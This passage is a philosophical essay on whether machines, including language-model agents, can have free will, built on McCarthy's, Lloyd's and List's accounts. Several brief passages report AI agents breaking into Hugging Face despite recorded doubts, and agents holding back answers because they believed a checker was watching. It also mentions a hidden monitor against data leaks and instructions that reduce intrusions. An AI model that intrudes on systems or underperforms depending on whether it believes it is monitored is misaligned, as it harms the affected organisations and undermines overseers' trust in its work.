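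This separates choices from reflexes. Someone who blinks when a twig comes towards their eye hasn't compared any consequences, but someone who considers the danger to their eyes before deciding whether to push through the bushes has. McCarthy thought that chess programs had free will in this sense and that almost no animals did. He doubted that a frog compares catching a fly with leaving it alone before flicking its tongue.

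McCarthy's test depends on what happens inside the agent. A noughts and crosses program can either look ahead at the results of each move or look up every position in a table. The two programs may play identically, but only the one that looks ahead has free will by his definition. So the sham Turing described is possible, but an engineer could expose it by reading the code.

With animals, the evidence has to come from cleverly designed experiments. McCarthy proposed one in which an ape moves a lever to push a prize off a shelf, to the left or to the right. The prize bounces off six baffles and lands in front of either this ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. An ape could learn the right lever movement for each arrangement by rote. But if it trained on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 straight away, we could reasonably conclude that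 it was predicting the path of the prize.

McCarthy also considered agents that care about how many choices they have. He defined situation A as at least as free as situation B if the agent can also bring about in A any change it could bring about in B with a single action. For example, someone who drives to work instead of cycling, in case they want to shop on the way home, is choosing the freer situation. People also make promises, often for good reasons, even though this leaves them less free.

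The account is too narrow in one way. McCarthy says that practice often replaces the comparison of consequences with an automatic response. Dreyfus's experienced driver, who changes gear without thinking, would therefore not be exercising free will. But changing gear differs from a knee-jerk reflex because the driver can stop as soon as there is a reason to. Voluntary action seems to require that the agent be able to step in and reconsider, even if it usually doesn't.

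McCarthy's rule is also too broad, because it takes the agent's preferences for granted. An addict may compare the consequences of taking a drug and refusing it, and then take it because craving makes them prefer it. The rule fits the addict as well as it fits greedy John. McCarthy knew that his account was incomplete, and deliberately left out praise, blame and the awareness of having a choice.

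### Why a determined decision can feel open

Lloyd, a professor at MIT, adapted the proof about the halting problem to try to explain why a decision feels open to the person making it even if it is fully determined.

Suppose one program could predict, within a fixed time limit, how any program will answer any yes-or-no question, with silence counting as "no". As in the earlier proof, we could then build a contrary program that predicts its own answer and gives the opposite. It would also finish within the limit, because reversing an answer takes almost no time. But no program can give the opposite of its own answer, so any method that can predict every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider does.

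Lloyd concludes that a person can't know what they will decide without doing at least as much work as the decision requires. This is a good explanation of why thinking something through feels different from looking up the result. But his claim that nobody can short-cut the process is too strong, because the theorem rules out only a short cut that works for every decider and every question.

His own example shows the difference. In a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same chile rellenos as always, as his wife knew he would. The theorem is also about the number of steps in a computation, not the time they take, so a faster computer could run through a person's decision and announce it first. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) asks whether there is a sensible definition of "computational sourcehood", roughly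 the idea that any good predictor of an agent must contain something very like the agent's own decision process. If that were true of people, their decisions would come from them in a firmer sense, however fast the predictor ran.

Lloyd ends with a test that a decider gives itself, made up of four questions:

- Am I a decider?
- Do I make my decisions by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
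- Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partly?
- Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anything that truthfully answers yes to all but the last question is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could pass, because it decides which programs run and must track its own memory use. Asking a chatbot would prove little, since it has learned from many texts in which people claim to have free will or deny it.

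Passing shows only that a system would have grounds for believing it has free will. Lloyd leaves open whether that belief is true. A compatibilist can take his theorems to justify an important feature of free will, and someone who thinks determinism rules out free will can take them to explain an illusion.

Unpredictability isn't a good sign of free will. List's friends can predict that he won't order alcohol because they know he dislikes it, but he still chooses his drink. Turing's small program on the Manchester computer was very hard to predict, but nobody would say it acted voluntarily.

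### List's three conditions

List (2025) offers a fuller definition, based on what people normally mean when they say that someone acted freely. A system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different things it could do.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

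List uses two counterfactual tests for causal control. Suppose he raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. His intention is the difference-making cause if he wouldn't have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances, such as a warmer room.

By these tests, his intention is a better explanation of the movement than his neurons are. The exact state of his brain at that moment caused his arm to rise, but it fails the test of removal. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, his brain would have been in a different state, and his arm would still have gone up. Changing his intention, however, changes what he does. A knee jerk has no intention behind it that could pass the tests.

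Dennett's chess program seems to meet all three conditions. It acts as if it wants to win and as if it knows that its queen is under attack, and it considers many legal moves. It plays something else if we remove the attacking piece, but saves the queen again if a different piece attacks it. A particular pattern of voltages fails the test of removal, because the same program would make the same move on another chip.

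List nevertheless denies that it has free will. He thinks we should ascribe free will only when treating a system as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than anything else. We can instead describe a chess program as a fixed rule that turns each position into the next, without mentioning choice. Here List directly contradicts McCarthy, who counted chess programs among the few things that do choose.

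List's reason is convincing for a thermostat but weaker for a strong chess program. The rule exists, but chess has about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and nobody could write the rule down except by saying that the program picks the move it rates best. List admits in a note that a description like this may not eliminate choice. He also says that a system could qualify if it is so complex that other explanations are impracticable. By that standard, the strongest chess programs have a better claim than he allows, although they choose only chess moves.

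A language-model agent has a wider range of options, but its goals may be less stable. Suppose a user asks one to book the cheapest train that reaches Leeds by noon, and it books a seven o'clock train for £20 rather than a nine o'clock train for £60. To test whether the aim of saving money made the difference, we can drop the word "cheapest" and see whether the agent still books the early train. We can also swap the prices, reword the request or list the trains in another order. If the agent always books whichever train is listed first, it fails the test, and it was misleading to say that it aimed to save money.

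These changes alter the agent's internal states only indirectly. The Othello researchers directly edited a network's internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed to match. In the maze study, most such edits had no effect on the language model's moves. Causal control may therefore be the condition with the least evidence in language models, even where their behaviour fits a goal well.

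### Determined below and open above

List's condition of alternative possibilities looks hard to meet for a machine that runs on deterministic algorithms, since only one thing can happen next. List answers by distinguishing levels of description. Many states of the circuits can realise the same state of the agent, so more than one action may be possible given the agent's beliefs, desires and options, even though only one is possible given the complete state of the circuits.

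In a toy model, two robots, A and B, each stand at a fork in a corridor, and each could be in either of two circuit states.

| Robot | Circuit state | State as an agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | wants the exit, has no idea where it is | goes left |
| A | 2 | wants the exit, has no idea where it is | goes right |
| B | 3 | wants the exit, believes it is on the left | goes left |
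| B | 4 | wants the exit, believes it is on the left | goes left |

Each circuit state has only one possible outcome. But A's state as an agent is the same in the first two rows, and that state can lead to left or right. According to List, if the best explanation of A's behaviour refers to its state as an agent, then A really has two possibilities.

Incompatibilists, who think free will can't exist if determinism is true, reply that this openness only reflects a coarse description. "A die is rolling in a cup" also leaves six results open, because it omits the facts that settle which one comes up. If A's circuits are in state 1, A will go left, and they argue that the fact that its circuits might have been in state 2 doesn't make it able to go right. Peter van Inwagen gave the classic argument for incompatibilism in 1983. He argued that if determinism is true, everything we do follows from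 the laws of nature and the state of the world before we were born. Neither is up to us, so what follows from them isn't up to us either.

List can answer that dice fail the condition of agency, and that only agents have options. Circuits don't have any, so it makes no sense to look for A's options in a description of its circuits. He is right about how people normally use "could". When we say that a diner could have ordered the soup, we aren't making a claim about every particle in their brain. But van Inwagen asks whether anyone deserves blame for an act that was settled before they were born, and a fact about how we explain behaviour doesn't obviously answer that.

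The toy model also raises a more direct problem for List. A's future is open, but none of its beliefs or desires settles which way it goes, so it has no more control than if it tossed a coin. B goes left for a reason, and its state as an agent allows one outcome. The future is open where the agent's reasons don't settle what it does, and most people would rather be like B.

List replies to this too, arguing that we can explain B's choice by its goals only if we assume that going right was an option B rejected. He says much the same about Martin Luther, who supposedly told the authorities that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. According to List, Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. This seems the better defence. But an option in this sense is very close to an action on McCarthy's list, and a deterministic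 agent can have such options without any openness at a higher level.

Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. In a software version of his argument, an AI agent might have a hidden monitor that would intervene if the agent were about to decide to leak customers' data. The agent considers leaking the data and decides against it for its own reasons, so the monitor does nothing. The agent couldn't have decided otherwise, but the monitor played no part in its decision. List still keeps alternatives as a condition, partly because most people picture a free choice as a fork in the road. Anyone Frankfurt persuades can drop that condition and rely on agency and control.

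Determinism doesn't separate machines from people, whether or not it is compatible with free will. If it rules out free will, it does so for both. If chance in the brain could restore free will, the random decay of a piece of radium could do the same for a computer. An incompatibilist who thinks that people are free and machines can't be has to find something in people that is neither determined nor random. In a survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists.

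### Stricter conditions

Some philosophers accept that machines can be agents but deny that they have free will. According to List, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial system can even be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They reserved free will for beings with special internal states like those of humans. Yet they granted that some artificial agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because they adapt to their surroundings. List would call that free will, so the disagreement is largely about whether the special states are necessary. His conditions for free will don't include them, and he thinks free will without them still gives people most of what they want from the idea.

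Farnsworth (2017), in *Can A Robot Have Free Will?*, argues that free will requires at least two nested levels of choice and goal, and an agent that can carry out its choice in the physical world. He thinks robots fall short mainly because they aren't "Kantian wholes", roughly systems whose parts produce and sustain one another. He expects even fairly simple organisms to qualify if they can learn. McCarthy ranks machines and organisms almost the other way round, placing chess programs above frogs.

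Farnsworth's idea of a self-sustaining whole can't explain the difference between voluntary and involuntary action, though, because a body sustains itself just as well during sleepwalking or a knee jerk. His nested levels of choice might explain the difference, but they don't obviously require a living body.

In 1971 Frankfurt added a condition that applies to McCarthy's addict. He compared an addict who wants the drug but also wants to be rid of that desire with one who doesn't care which desires move him. The reluctant addict has a desire about his desires, and when the craving wins, he doesn't act of his own free will. Frankfurt called a creature with no desires about its desires a *wanton*, and denied that it had free will. Greedy John and the chess program both seem to be wantons, since neither has any attitude to its own preferences.

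Language models at least write as if they had such attitudes. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 recorded doubts about what they were doing, but these doubts rarely stopped them. The agents may have resembled reluctant addicts, or the doubts may have been text with no influence on anything. A reluctant addict also shows his wish to stop in what he does, such as throwing away his supply or asking a friend to lock him in. An agent would provide similar evidence if, without being told to, it took steps to prevent one of its own tendencies from guiding it later.

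The philosopher Sasha Mudd demands still more. In an Aeon essay quoted in Science and Culture Today, she objects to a computer scientist who told an audience that intelligence is just optimisation. She contrasts David Hume, for whom reason serves desires it didn't choose, with Immanuel Kant, for whom reason can also ask whether an end is worth pursuing and whether pursuing it treats other people as mere tools. She argues that a mechanical being is pushed by its earlier states, whereas a rational one can act for the sake of a future it has imagined and proposed for itself. She thinks the Hugging Face incident shows Hume's picture returning, because the agents were good at pursuing an end but, in her view, didn't judge it.

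Part of this contrast is too sharp. McCarthy's choosers also represent futures that don't exist yet, and a chess program examines positions that have never occurred. Their earlier states determine which futures they represent, but that may be true of people as well. The power to judge ends is a more serious requirement. A chatbot's refusals may just reflect its training, so a better test would be whether it applies its moral reasons consistently to cases its trainers never considered, including cases where those reasons count against an aim it was trained to pursue.

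Still, Mudd's requirement is too strong for voluntary action in general. A two-year-old takes a biscuit on purpose long before they can ask whether an end is worthy of them. List separates free will from moral responsibility for this reason. He thinks great apes probably have free will but largely lack the moral thinking that responsibility requires. A machine could similarly choose what it does without being a fit target for blame.

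Unpopular Front's *Reason v. Rule* uses Aristotle to reach a conclusion like Mudd's. Aristotle distinguished technique, which follows set procedures, from practical wisdom, which judges what to do in a particular case and comes only with long experience. On this view, AI has only technique, so it can behave but can't deliberate or truly act. Like Dreyfus's argument about relevance, this applies better to Cyc than to a learned system. It is a separate question whether learned systems can know what is good for people, and not just respond well to particular cases.

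Lloyd, Farnsworth and List all say that free will doesn't require consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, set aside the question of whether a chess program "wants" to win. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether an AI system becomes conscious and has wants matters for predicting what it will do. If so, List's approach should detect the difference, because a conscious system's behaviour would need a different explanation. If consciousness makes no difference to behaviour, it may still matter a great deal for how we should treat a machine, but not for predicting what the machine will do.

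### Do some machines already qualify?

In 2025, Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychologist, applied List's statement of the three conditions to AI agents built on large language models and concluded that some current agents have "functional free will". One of his examples was Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft by having a language model propose tasks, write code to carry them out and revise the code when it fails.

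List considers Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he doesn't claim that any current system qualifies. He also dislikes the label "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will than a "physical" kind. In his view, there is only one kind, and it belongs to agents, not to their circuits or neurons.

Voyager arguably has agency and alternatives, since it pursues tasks and selects among them. Researchers gave it the general aim of making as many discoveries as possible, but an employee can also act voluntarily while working on somebody else's project. A more common objection is that such systems do nothing until someone prompts them. List quotes Sven Nyholm's conclusion that we should see their agency as part of a collaboration that people start and supervise. List replies that an agent can be dormant between tasks, like a hibernating animal, and still make choices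 when it is active. A drone that guarded a coastline for months and dealt with threats nobody had foreseen would be taking the initiative most of that time.

Causal control remains the hardest condition to establish. The agents at Hugging Face are a useful case because their written reasoning suggests that they held back their answers because they mistakenly believed there was a checker. To test whether that belief controlled their behavior, researchers could put copies of the agents in the same situation and convince some of them that there was no checker. They could then vary the task and the wording for the rest, and see whether the belief still made them hold back.

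OpenAI found that the instructions used in its public products can make a model far less likely to break into other systems, but this doesn't show whether the model acts voluntarily. A clerk who stops gambling at work when a new rule forbids it is in control of what he does, because he understands the rule and has a reason to obey it, whereas a sleepwalker who stops when somebody turns on the light is not. To tell which one the model resembles, researchers would need to change how the model interprets the instructions while keeping the wording as similar as possible.
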